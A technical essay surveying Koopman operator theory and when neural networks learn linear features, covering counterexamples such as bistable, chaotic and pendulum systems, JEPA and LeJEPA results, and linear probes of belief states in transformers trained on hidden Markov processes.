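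The system d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ shows why. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and every positive starting point leads to 1. Let *z*(*x*) be any continuous lift. Trajectories between 0 and 1 are bounded, so their lifts are too, and a linear system whose trajectories are all bounded can increase the distance between two of them by at most some fixed factor *M*. If a trajectory starts at a small positive *x*, its lift starts near *z*(0), which is fixed, and converges to *z*(1). The distance from *z*(0) to *z*(1) is therefore at most *M* times the distance from *z*(0) to *z*(*x*). This bound goes to zero as *x* approaches 0, so *z*(0) = *z*(1). The same argument gives *z*(0) = *z*(−1).

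Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed systems in the plane that the theorem does not cover because some of their trajectories go to infinity. These systems can have any finite number of isolated equilibria and still admit a finite closed set with a linear readout, although the version with two equilibria uses a 20-dimensional space.

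| System | Isolated equilibria | All trajectories bounded | Countably many limit sets | Continuous one-to-one lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ | 3 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Rotating sphere | 2 | Yes | No, each circle of latitude is one | Yes |
| Arathoon and Kvalheim's plane | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

These exceptions do not cover the most familiar case, a system with two or more stable outcomes, such as a switch. Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that no continuous one-to-one lift exists on a connected space containing an attractor whose basin is not the whole space. A lift that works inside the basin has to go to infinity at the basin's edge. For example, when *x* changes at the rate *x* − *x*³, the observable 1/*x*² − 1 follows an exactly linear equation and decays to 0 for positive *x*, but it goes to infinity as *x* approaches 0.

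The indicator function of a basin avoids the problem because it jumps at the basin's edge. Liu and colleagues construct a discontinuous one-to-one lift with two observables for a close relative of the system above. But a network that receives the state as real numbers normally computes a continuous function of them, so it can only approximate the jump. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with dense enough data and short enough time steps, no continuous lift that separates the limit sets can fit a linear update perfectly. Training a network to make its updates exactly linear would therefore push it to merge the outcomes. The theorem does not apply to Othello or text, because their states or inputs are discrete and no continuous path connects one to another.

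### Chaos

The doubling map takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 to 2*x* and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. It is chaotic, since each step doubles any small error in *x*. Natural observables for it are the waves

*e*ₖ(*x*) = cos(2π*kx*) + *i* sin(2π*kx*),

where the whole number *k* is the frequency. Doubling *x* doubles the frequency, so *Ke*ₖ = *e*₂ₖ. If we start with *e*₁ and add whatever the updates require, as we did for the quadratic system, we need *e*₂, then *e*₄, then *e*₈, and the set never closes.

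Choosing different observables doesn't help, because constants are the only finite closed set. Any observable *g* with a finite average square is a sum of waves with coefficients *c*ₖ. *Kg* contains only even frequencies, and its coefficient at frequency 2*k* is *c*ₖ. If *Kg* = λ*g* with λ ≠ 0, the coefficients of *g* must be zero at odd frequencies, then at twice an odd number, then at four times an odd number and so on, which leaves only the constant. The operator also preserves the average square of every observable. This rules out λ = 0, and it means that any finite closed set consists of combinations of eigenfunctions, all of which are constant.

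The map is also mixing, which means that any correlation between present and future gradually disappears. For *e*₁ it is gone after one step, because the next value is *e*₂, which is uncorrelated with *e*₁. Dynamic mode decomposition fitted to *e*₁ alone would therefore predict zero at every future step.

A small linear description can still work over a limited time. The eleven waves *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₄, …, *e*₁₀₂₄ predict *e*₁ exactly for ten steps. But the prediction requires a precise value of *x*, since a change of 1/2048 in *x* reverses the sign of *e*₁₀₂₄.

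Noise, perhaps surprisingly, makes a small linear description easier to find. Suppose each step also adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.05. The expected next value of *e*ₖ is then *e*₂ₖ times exp(−2π²*k*²·0.05²), a factor that falls quickly with the frequency:

| Frequency *k* | Factor in one step | Size of the forecast for *e*₁ after that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
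| 2 | 0.821 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.454 | 0.355 |
| 8 | 0.043 | 0.015 |

With just these four waves, a linear model forecasts the expected value of *e*₁ exactly for three steps. From the fourth step on, the expected value is within 0.015 of zero, so the model can predict zero with little error.

### The pendulum

A system can lack a small linear description without being chaotic. For example, a frictionless pendulum takes 18% longer over swings that reach 90 degrees than over very small ones, and 2.4 times as long over swings that reach 170 degrees. Because its frequency varies continuously with its energy, the pendulum has what is called a continuous spectrum.

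This rules out a finite closed set from which we could work out where the pendulum is in its swing. A pendulum with period *T* is back where it started after time *T*, so a continuous eigenfunction that oscillates at a fixed frequency ω must be zero throughout that swing unless ω*T* is a multiple of 2π. If ω is not 0, only isolated values of *T* meet this condition, so the eigenfunction is zero on all other swings and, by continuity, on these too. That leaves only functions that stay constant during each swing, such as the energy. Since lifts of periodic motion neither grow nor decay, eigenfunctions span every finite closed set here, so every function in such a set is also constant during each swing.

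Lusch and colleagues got around this by adding an auxiliary network to their encoder and decoder. The encoder turns the pendulum's angle and speed into a pair (*y*₁, *y*₂). The auxiliary network computes a frequency from *y*₁² + *y*₂², and the model rotates the pair at that frequency, so each swing becomes a circle traced at its own speed. The predictions stay accurate for less time at higher energies.

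Breunung and Kogelbauer (2024), in *Learning Global Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, object that this model is nonlinear because the matrix depends on the state it multiplies. They are right, though their own alternative is similar in that it maps the pendulum to a linear oscillator but needs another network to learn the period of each swing. The pendulum has a family of linear laws, and its energy, which is conserved, determines which one applies. A network could store the pair and the energy along directions and still have to update them nonlinearly.

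One law is nearly enough if all the swings are narrow. Below 20 degrees, using the small-swing frequency gives an error of less than 0.8% of a cycle per swing, which adds up to at most about 8% of a cycle after ten swings.

### Systems with many parts

Many systems consist of parts that barely affect one another, such as the domains of a large molecule. If the parts are independent, the product of an eigenfunction of one part and an eigenfunction of another is an eigenfunction of the whole, even when the parts move randomly. If each of *m* parts has *r* eigenfunctions, including the constant 1, there are *r*ᵐ such products.

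In *Score the Algebra, Not the Span*, Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) studied how this affects methods that model a system by its most predictable modes. They simulated eight particles with ten degrees of freedom in total. Two particles hop slowly around rings of ten wells each, and the other six flip quickly between two wells. Multiplying the modes of the two rings gives about 100 products with strengths of at least 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfectly predictable. Each fast particle has only one strong mode, at about 0.55. A model that takes the strongest modes first will therefore include all of these products before it includes any fast particle.

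The experiment confirmed this. Neural networks trained to find the best 30 or 80 modes captured none of the predictable variation in independent fast particles, and information about these particles appeared only at around 100 to 120 modes. Kozdoba and Mannor call this linear masking. The training objective caused it. When they started from a network that already carried information about the fast particles, training removed that information while the score on held-out data kept improving.

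Their alternative credits a model with everything one can compute from its coordinates, including products. With this approach, ten coordinates were enough to predict the fast particles about as well as the full state does. They also prove that, in principle, just over twice as many coordinates as the system's intrinsic dimension are always enough. The theory assumes noisy dynamics, so it excludes deterministic systems, and all the data are simulated.

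The world can have a small linear description despite linear masking. When its parts are independent, we can take the union of their closed sets, and the sizes add instead of multiplying. For Kozdoba and Mannor's system without coupling, the union has roughly nine observables for each ring, one for each fast particle, and the constant, or 25 in all. A method that ranks modes by strength misses this set because it also rewards capturing products that the set leaves out. So even when a small linear description exists, whether a model finds it depends on what the training rewards.

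### Is the linear operator easier to learn?

In *Koopman Operators for Modeling Dynamical Systems and Time Series*, Shalizi wonders whether learning an infinite-dimensional linear operator is any easier than learning the finite-dimensional nonlinear map directly. The doubling map illustrates the doubt, since its rule fits on one line but no useful finite set of functions is closed under its operator.

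The best reply is probably that nobody needs the whole operator. Once we have a dictionary of observables, finding the best matrix is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution, while fitting a nonlinear map usually takes a search. A few observables may also answer the question we care about, such as which basin the system is in, even when we can't determine the rest of the state. But much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the observables. Computing the indicator function of a basin, for example, requires knowing where every trajectory ends up, which can be as hard as solving the system.

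Short forecasts make the linear approach look better than it is. If a matrix is wrong by at most ε at each step and does not amplify errors, its forecast after *t* steps is wrong by at most *t*ε, so an approximately closed set can be good enough for a while. In fact, every deterministic system has an exact linear description over a fixed number of steps *T*. Take any observable *g* and form the list

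*g*(*x*), *g*(*F*(*x*)), …, *g*(*F*ᵀ(*x*)),

where *F*ᵀ means *F* applied *T* times. At each step, every entry except the last takes the present value of its right-hand neighbour, which is a linear update. The first entry is therefore predictable for *T* steps, but only because the lift has already computed the future.

Every system has such a list, so its existence can't explain why a network would have linear features for some systems and not others. The list reflects something particular about a system only if it closes, meaning that the next value of the last entry is also a weighted sum of the entries. The list for the pointer's cosine closes with two entries. The list for *e*₁ in the noisy doubling map nearly closes with four, but without the noise it doesn't close with any finite number.

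## When a model that predicts such a system should learn linear features

The list *g*(*x*), *g*(*F*(*x*)), …, *g*(*F*ᵀ(*x*)) is also what a network must output to forecast *g* at every step from 0 to *T* ahead. Its entries are the values of *g*, *Kg*, …, *K*ᵀ*g* at *x*, where *K*ᵀ means *K* applied *T* times. This gives a short argument from linear dynamics to linear features.

In this argument, *F* is the rule of the system that the network predicts. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) uses the Koopman operator differently, treating a transformer's layers as the time steps.

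### From forecasts to probes

The argument has four premises about the network:

1. Its input determines the state *x* of the system.
2. Its task is to predict the observable *g* at horizons 0 to *T*.
3. Its predictions are accurate.
4. Its readout is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.

Let *h*(*x*) be the activations in the last hidden layer, and let *w*ₜ and *b*ₜ be the readout's weights and constant for horizon *t*. Then the premises amount to

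*w*ₜ·*h*(*x*) + *b*ₜ = *g*(*F*ᵗ(*x*)) = (*K*ᵗ*g*)(*x*) for *t* = 0, 1, …, *T*.

This equation also makes *w*ₜ, with its constant, a linear probe for *K*ᵗ*g*. The last hidden layer must therefore linearly encode *g*, *Kg*, …, *K*ᵀ*g*. It must also linearly encode every weighted sum of them, because a weighted sum of linear probes is a linear probe.

The conclusion is the same if the system is random, because the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the expected value of *g*, which is again (*K*ᵗ*g*)(*x*). If the predictions are approximate, the probes have the same errors as the predictions.

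This argument applies to any *F*. For example, under the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), a network that predicts *x* at horizons 0 to *T* must linearly encode polynomials of degree 1, 2, 4, …, 2ᵀ. Each additional horizon requires another direction, until the layer has no dimensions left.

A small linear description of the system limits the number of directions needed. If *g* belongs to a closed set of *n* observables, every *K*ᵗ*g* is a weighted sum of those *n*, so *n* directions are enough for all horizons. The first *n* horizons (0 to *n* − 1) also determine the rest, because *K*ⁿ*g* and all later terms are weighted sums of *g*, …, *K*ⁿ⁻¹*g*. So if a network has learned only those horizons, linear probes must also exist for horizons it never trained on.

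The conclusion covers only the last hidden layer. An earlier layer can hold the state in some other form, as long as the layers in between convert it. The last layer may also contain other information in nonlinear form if the readout ignores it.

### The quadratic system again

In the quadratic system, *x*₁ becomes 0.9*x*₁ and *x*₂ becomes 0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁². Suppose a network with a linear readout predicts *x*₂:

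| Horizon | Required function of the present state | Value at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x*₂ | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁² | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.25*x*₂ + 0.4061*x*₁² | 0.9061 |
| 3 | 0.125*x*₂ + 0.4064*x*₁² | 0.6564 |

All four functions are weighted sums of *x*₂ and *x*₁². The first two rows are enough to build a probe for *x*₁², which subtracts half of the forecast for horizon 0 from the forecast for horizon 1 and divides the result by 0.31. At (1, 2), this gives (1.31 − 1)/0.31 = 1. Dividing by 0.31 magnifies errors, so if both forecasts can be off by 0.01, the value for *x*₁² can be off by almost 0.05.

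Later forecasts need no further directions, because each one is 1.31 times the forecast before it minus 0.405 times the one before that. For horizon 2, this gives 1.31·1.31 − 0.405·2 = 0.9061. (The multiplier is the sum of the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.81. It equals the forecast for horizon 1 only by coincidence.)

The network never needs *x*₁ itself. The states (1, 2) and (−1, 2) lead to the same values of *x*₂ forever, so the network can give them identical activations. The required features therefore depend on what the network predicts, even though the system stays the same:

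| Prediction target | Features the last hidden layer must encode linearly |
|---|---|
| *x*₂, one step ahead only | 0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁² |
| *x*₂, at every horizon | *x*₂ and *x*₁² |
| *x*₁, at every horizon | *x*₁ |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂, at every horizon | *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁² |

One-step prediction requires only *Kg*. The states (1, 2) and (0, 2.62) both lead to *x*₂ = 1.31 after one step, so a one-step predictor could merge them in its last layer, but after two steps *x*₂ is 0.9061 from the first and 0.655 from the second. The combination 0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁² also does not update linearly on its own. *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (2025) makes the related point that an ordinary learned representation only has to contain enough information about the target, while a Koopman representation must also support a linear step forward.

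This limits the argument considerably, because many models learn only to predict the next step and make longer forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in. But one step is enough if the targets include every quantity in the closed set. A network that predicts the next values of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁² must also linearly encode their present values, because the matrix that updates them is invertible.

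A network that predicts many horizons rarely loses part of the state, as *x*₂ loses the sign of *x*₁. Mezić cites a theorem by Takens about smooth, invertible dynamics on a compact *m*-dimensional space. For typical systems and observables of this kind, the values of one observable at 2*m* + 1 successive steps determine the state. With a two-dimensional state, predicting five horizons would therefore usually force the last layer to encode features that together identify the state. But recovering the state from those features may take a nonlinear function.

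### What the readout contributes

The world determines how many directions the forecasts need and whether the features in those directions form a closed set. The features are linear because the architecture has a linear readout.

Suppose we replace the linear readout with arbitrary functions *r*ₜ, so that the prediction for horizon *t* is *r*ₜ(*h*(*x*)). If *h* is one-to-one, *r*ₜ can recover the state from the activations, apply *F* to it *t* times and evaluate *g*. Any invertible encoding of the state then allows perfect predictions, whether or not the system has a small linear description. In the quadratic system, the last layer could contain just *x*₁ and *x*₂, or *x*₁³ and *x*₁ + *x*₂. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary independently and symmetrically around zero, no linear probe on the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) predicts *x*₁² better than the average of *x*₁² does.

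Mezić proves a general version of this. If two one-to-one representations of a system have the same number of dimensions, a bijection maps one to the other and converts the first's update rule into the second's. A model whose readout can compute this bijection therefore can't predict more accurately by using the representation with the linear rule. Real readouts have limited capacity, so some encodings may still work better than others.

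If a network with a linear readout forecasts *g* well at ten horizons, linear probes for those ten forecasts must succeed, even in a chaotic system, so their success is weak evidence for a small closed set. It would be better evidence if the number of directions stopped growing as the experimenter added horizons, or if a network was trained on only a few horizons and linear probes also worked for much later horizons.

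### Networks that predict their own activations

Linear features can also arise without a linear readout, if the training loss applies directly to the activations. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained this way. It turns each observation into a vector of activations and learns to predict the vector for a later observation, instead of the observation itself.

The closest published argument to the one above is probably by Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. They consider time series from several regimes, such as different kinds of waves, where each series stays in one regime. The indicator function of each regime is then a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. They prove that an idealised JEPA with a linear predictor minimises its loss if its activations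 encode these indicators and its predictor leaves them unchanged.

The loss alone does not select this solution. In the quadratic system, a network that outputs *x*₁² and predicts 0.81 times its present output also has zero loss, and so does one that always outputs zero. In experiments with 18 regimes, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues found that the result depended on how the predictor was initialized. When it started as the identity matrix, it ended only 2.3% away from the identity. When it started as a random matrix, it reached an equally low loss but mixed the regimes together.

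The training objective also mattered. When Ruiz-Morales and colleagues used a nonlinear predictor and sorted the activations into 18 clusters, on average 65% of the activations in a cluster belonged to its most common regime. The figure was 39% for an autoencoder with the same encoder architecture and data, which was trained to reconstruct its input.

### The LeJEPA theorem

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a stronger result for LeJEPA, a version of JEPA with an explicit safeguard against constant outputs. They assume that the world has *N* hidden variables, or latents, such as the positions of objects. An unknown nonlinear process, such as a camera, turns the latents into observations. Each latent *z*ᵢ follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the others, and changes by the rule

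next *z*ᵢ = ρ*z*ᵢ + √(1 − ρ²)·noise,

where the noise is also standard normal and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values.

The network has *N* outputs. Training minimises the expected squared distance between the outputs for two successive observations, while the outputs themselves must follow a standard normal distribution. Let *h*(*z*) be the output when the latents are *z*. The theorem is that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and that the network reaches this minimum only if

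*h*(*z*) = *Qz*

for some orthogonal matrix *Q*, meaning a rotation or reflection. The network must undo the camera's nonlinearity, even though it never observes the latents.

The proof rests on Koopman eigenfunctions, and Klindt and colleagues themselves identify the operator they use as the Koopman operator of a random system. For a single latent, its eigenfunctions are the Hermite polynomials: *z* with eigenvalue ρ, *z*² − 1 with eigenvalue ρ², *z*³ − 3*z* with eigenvalue ρ³, and so on. The second case is easy to check, because the expected next value of *z*² − 1 is

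ρ²*z*² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(*z*² − 1).

With several latents, products such as *z*₁*z*₂ also count as degree 2 and have eigenvalue ρ².

Since every output has variance 1, minimising the distance between successive outputs is the same as maximising their correlation. If a share *w*₁ of an output's variance comes from degree 1, *w*₂ from degree 2 and so on, the correlation is *w*₁ρ + *w*₂ρ² + *w*₃ρ³ + …. This is largest when *w*₁ = 1, so the output has to be linear in the latents. For example, if ρ = 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one with half its variance from degree 1 and half from degree 2 has a correlation of 0.855.

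The matrix *Q* can mix the latents, so that one output might be (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2. Each latent is still represented linearly. Because *Q* is orthogonal, its *i*-th column is both a probe for *z*ᵢ and a steering vector that raises *z*ᵢ by 1 without changing the others. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the latents if different latents affect different sets of observed variables.

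### Why the latents have to be normal

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse: among worlds with independent latents, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only normally distributed latents guarantee linear recovery. Klindt and colleagues work in continuous time for this proof, with noise of constant strength *c*. If a latent has probability density *p*, the expected value of an observable φ changes at the rate

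*c*(φ″ + (log *p*)′φ′).

For φ(*z*) = *z*, this rate is *c*(log *p*)′. If the latent has mean zero, it is an eigenfunction only if the rate is a negative multiple of *z*. Then log *p* is a constant minus a multiple of *z*², so *p* is a normal distribution.

The step to continuous time matters because, in discrete time, a linear function of *z* can be an eigenfunction even though *z* is not normal. For example, the rule that halves *z* and then adds either 0 or ½ with equal probability keeps *z* uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and *z* − ½ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ½.

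For other distributions in the continuous-time setting, the slowest eigenfunction is still monotonic, so the network can recover a stretched version of each latent. The stretching may be slight, as it is for a particle that diffuses between two walls at 0 and 1, where the slowest eigenfunction is cos(π*z*). (The walls break the additive-noise assumption, but the same equation for the rate applies between them.) A straight line explains 98.6% of the variance of cos(π*z*), so a linear probe would barely detect the stretching. We could also call cos(π*z*) the feature, as with the colours in Othello, and then the network represents it exactly linearly.

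The latents must also change at similar speeds. If one latent has ρ = 0.99 and another has ρ = 0.9, the square of the slow latent, minus 1, has eigenvalue 0.98, which is higher than the fast latent's 0.9. Klindt and colleagues found in simulations that the network then encoded the squared term instead of the fast latent. Kozdoba and Mannor observed a similar effect, linear masking, in which products of slow modes take the place of fast particles.

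### Experiments with LeJEPA

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latents with *R*² above 0.999, where *R*² is the share of variance that a linear fit explains. Linear probes on the raw observations reached only about 0.72 to 0.78. With 4,096 latents, the method did equally well but needed larger training batches. The encoder's structure allowed it to invert the mixing of the latents, so the simulations tested whether training finds the solution, not whether an arbitrary architecture could represent it.

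Klindt and colleagues ran a more realistic test on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles were the latents. When they drew the angles from the normal process above, *R*² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and higher. When they took the angles from the movements of an arm under a trained controller, linear functions of the angles explained at most half of the variance of the outputs. Probes that predicted the two angles from the outputs did better, with *R*² of 0.80 and 0.78 at a gap of eight frames.

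The arm, the renderer and the network architecture were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the statistics of the movements. But those movements violated several assumptions at once. The angles were not normally distributed, changed at different speeds, and could wrap around, so the experiment doesn't show which violation mattered most.

Klindt and colleagues also added a learned predictor, so training compared the later output with a function of the earlier one. In a simulation with eight latents, *R*² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a nonlinear one. They regard the nonlinear predictor's result as purely empirical, because a flexible predictor might compensate for a nonlinear distortion of the outputs.

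The eigenfunctions explain this result too. The best possible predictor of an output leaves an error variance of 1 − (*w*₁ρ² + *w*₂ρ⁴ + *w*₃ρ⁶ + …), which is again smallest when *w*₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.19 for a linear output and 0.34 for one of degree 2. No predictor can remove this gap, because the noise makes nonlinear outputs harder to predict. Without noise the gap would disappear, since a flexible predictor could then forecast any invertible encoding of the state perfectly.

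## Hidden processes and text: linear structure in prediction from the past

The argument from forecasts to linear probes assumed that the network's input determines the state of the system. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and many states of the world could have produced the same sequence. At best, the model can assign probabilities to those states. A version of the argument still works if these probabilities replace the state, but the output layer of a language model complicates it.

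### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of symbols from an unobserved Markov chain. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the chain's current state, and then the chain transitions. Suppose the chain has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. The symbol is "a" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, and otherwise it is "b".

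The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. If it is (0.5, 0.5) and the next symbol is "a", we update it as follows:

1. Multiply each probability by the chance of "a" in that state, which gives (0.4, 0.15).
2. Let the chain move. The first entry becomes 0.9·0.4 + 0.1·0.15 = 0.375 and the second becomes 0.1·0.4 + 0.9·0.15 = 0.175.
3. Divide by the total, 0.55, to get (0.682, 0.318).

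The first two steps are linear, so one matrix can do both. If we write beliefs as row vectors, the matrix *T*ₐ for "a" has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), and the matrix for "b" has rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.07, 0.63). The division is the only nonlinear step, and we can postpone it as long as we like. Multiplying (0.375, 0.175) by *T*ₐ again gives (0.27525, 0.07725), whose sum, 0.3525, is the probability of "aa".

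The probability of any future sequence is a weighted sum of the beliefs. For example, if η₁ is the belief in the first state, the probability that the next symbol is "a" might be 0.3 + 0.5η₁. A network that outputs this probability through a linear readout must encode η₁ linearly, because a probe can recover η₁ by subtracting 0.3 from the output and doubling the result.

Belief states also fit into Koopman theory. The next belief state is random because it depends on the next symbol. From (0.682, 0.318), "a" leads to a belief of 0.781 in the first state, and "b" leads to 0.404. If we average over the two symbols, weighted by their probabilities, the division in step 3 cancels out. The expected next belief is then the present belief multiplied by the chain's transition matrix, which gives 0.645 for the first state. So the beliefs are a closed set of observables, although each update is nonlinear.

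### Pasts against futures

We can measure the size of a process's linear description without knowing its hidden states. The Hankel matrix has a row for every past and a column for every future, and each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. Here is a corner of it for the two-state process:

| Past | Future: nothing | Future: "a" | Future: "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.55 | 0.3525 |
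| "a" | 0.55 | 0.3525 | 0.2434 |
| "aa" | 0.3525 | 0.2434 | 0.1733 |

The third row is 0.99 times the second minus 0.192 times the first. Every row of the infinite matrix is a weighted sum of the first two, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2.

Suppose a linear predictor turns each past into *n* numbers and computes the probability of each future as a weighted sum of them. Its table of predictions is then the product of a matrix with *n* columns and a matrix with *n* rows, so the table has rank at most *n*. The table of correct predictions is the Hankel matrix with each row divided by the probability of its past, which doesn't change the rank. An exact linear predictor therefore needs at least as many numbers as the rank of the Hankel matrix.

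Fliess proved in 1974 that this many numbers are also enough for a weighted automaton. Like a hidden Markov model, a weighted automaton has one matrix per symbol, and multiplying the matrices for a sequence's symbols gives the sequence's probability, but the matrices may have negative entries. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses a nearly equivalent class of models. Some of the paper's processes need only three numbers, although no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate these processes.

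### Belief states in trained networks

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn belief states. The first process it used, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state mostly emits its own symbol and usually persists. The belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations.

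The regression recovered the fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of 0.0004. When Shai and colleagues fitted it to only 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, it mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is a given state's own symbol is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that state, so the next-symbol probabilities form a smaller copy of the same fractal. Finding the fractal in the network therefore does not show that the network represents more than its next prediction.

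The second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It can distinguish a representation of belief states from one of next-bit predictions, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer represented the belief states linearly, but a regression on the activations of all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. So the network kept information useful only for later predictions, though its final layer did not preserve all of it.

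Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The process and the transformer architecture together therefore don't guarantee linear belief states, so something about training must favour them.

The architecture affects how a network computes its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on variants of Mess3. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. After attention, the activations formed a fractal different from that of the belief states. It matched a sum of separate corrections to the initial belief, one for each past symbol. The next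 part of the layer, a small nonlinear network, turned it into the fractal of belief states.

The weight on a past symbol shrank by a constant factor with each step further back. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, this factor is 1 − 3*x*, an eigenvalue of the hidden chain's transition matrix, which is 0.55 for *x* = 0.15. The process therefore determined the rate of decay, but the additive form came from attention.

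Riechers and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, both developed linear representations of the predicted belief geometry. Networks with random weights fitted it much less well. We'd expect this if the linear features came from the data. But transformers and LSTMs both normally end in a linear output layer followed by a softmax, so the comparison doesn't vary the readout.

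### Several hidden processes at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent processes. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of their symbols, and nothing in the training data marked it as a combination. A belief state over the joint process varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate belief states for the five processes need 5·2 = 10.

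Initially, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. After training, it took 11, and the five belief states lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. The networks in Kozdoba and Mannor's experiments missed this compact solution when they learned products of modes first.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate belief states were no longer enough for the best prediction. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded them only later. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separate representations.

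In each of these processes, as in Mess3, the belief state corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the next symbol. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the network arranges its predictions than about whether it stores anything beyond them.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran an experiment closer to language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

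Linear regression on the best single layer predicted the ideal observer's belief state with an *R*² of 0.49. The most probable state in the predicted belief was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control network trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any other state reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the direction in recent text, and the remaining 0.08 seems to depend on how the hidden state moves.

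### The softmax difficulty

The linear readout of a language model produces scores called logits. The softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The last layer must therefore linearly encode differences between log-probabilities, as in the example of "queen" and "king".

In the two-state process, the difference between the logits for "a" and "b" must equal

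ln[(0.3 + 0.5η₁) / (0.7 − 0.5η₁)],

which is not a linear function of η₁. A network could predict perfectly with this quantity along a direction and no exact linear probe for the belief. The argument from linear readouts thus gives linear log-probabilities, not linear belief states.

A high *R*² from a linear probe is poor evidence that the network represents probabilities rather than their logarithms. If η₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight-line fit from the log-odds above explains 99.8% of its variance. Even if "a" had probability 0.999 in one state and 0.001 in the other, the fit would still explain about 92%.

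Interventions give better evidence. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three ways of finding directions for the belief state in the original Mess3 transformer. The first was ordinary regression, as in the 2024 experiments. The second was ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the penalty chosen for its effect on steering. The third trained the directions on the results of interventions.

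| Method | Error in recovering beliefs | Error in the output after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The directions that recovered the beliefs almost perfectly had practically no effect on the output. The ordinary probe had 91.5% of its squared weight on one direction along which the activations hardly vary. The other two methods found directions that do affect the output, but the triangles they recovered were visibly distorted.

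The softmax may explain the distortion. After the final normalisation, only the linear output layer and the softmax remain, so a direction can steer the output only by changing log-probabilities. By a rough calculation for Mess3, the best linear fit from exact log-probabilities to beliefs has a squared error of about 0.003 summed over the three states, or 0.001 per state. The two successful steering methods have errors of the same order of magnitude. Emneby and colleagues do not test this explanation.

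Longer training does not seem to make the linear belief states exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original experiment, and the probe's error fell roughly as a power law. But in a single run that lasted ten times longer still, the error eventually rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the activations approach a representation close to the ideal belief states but not identical to them, because a finite transformer can't compute those states exactly. The softmax may be another reason, since the output layer doesn't require beliefs to lie along exact directions.

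### Probabilities or their logarithms

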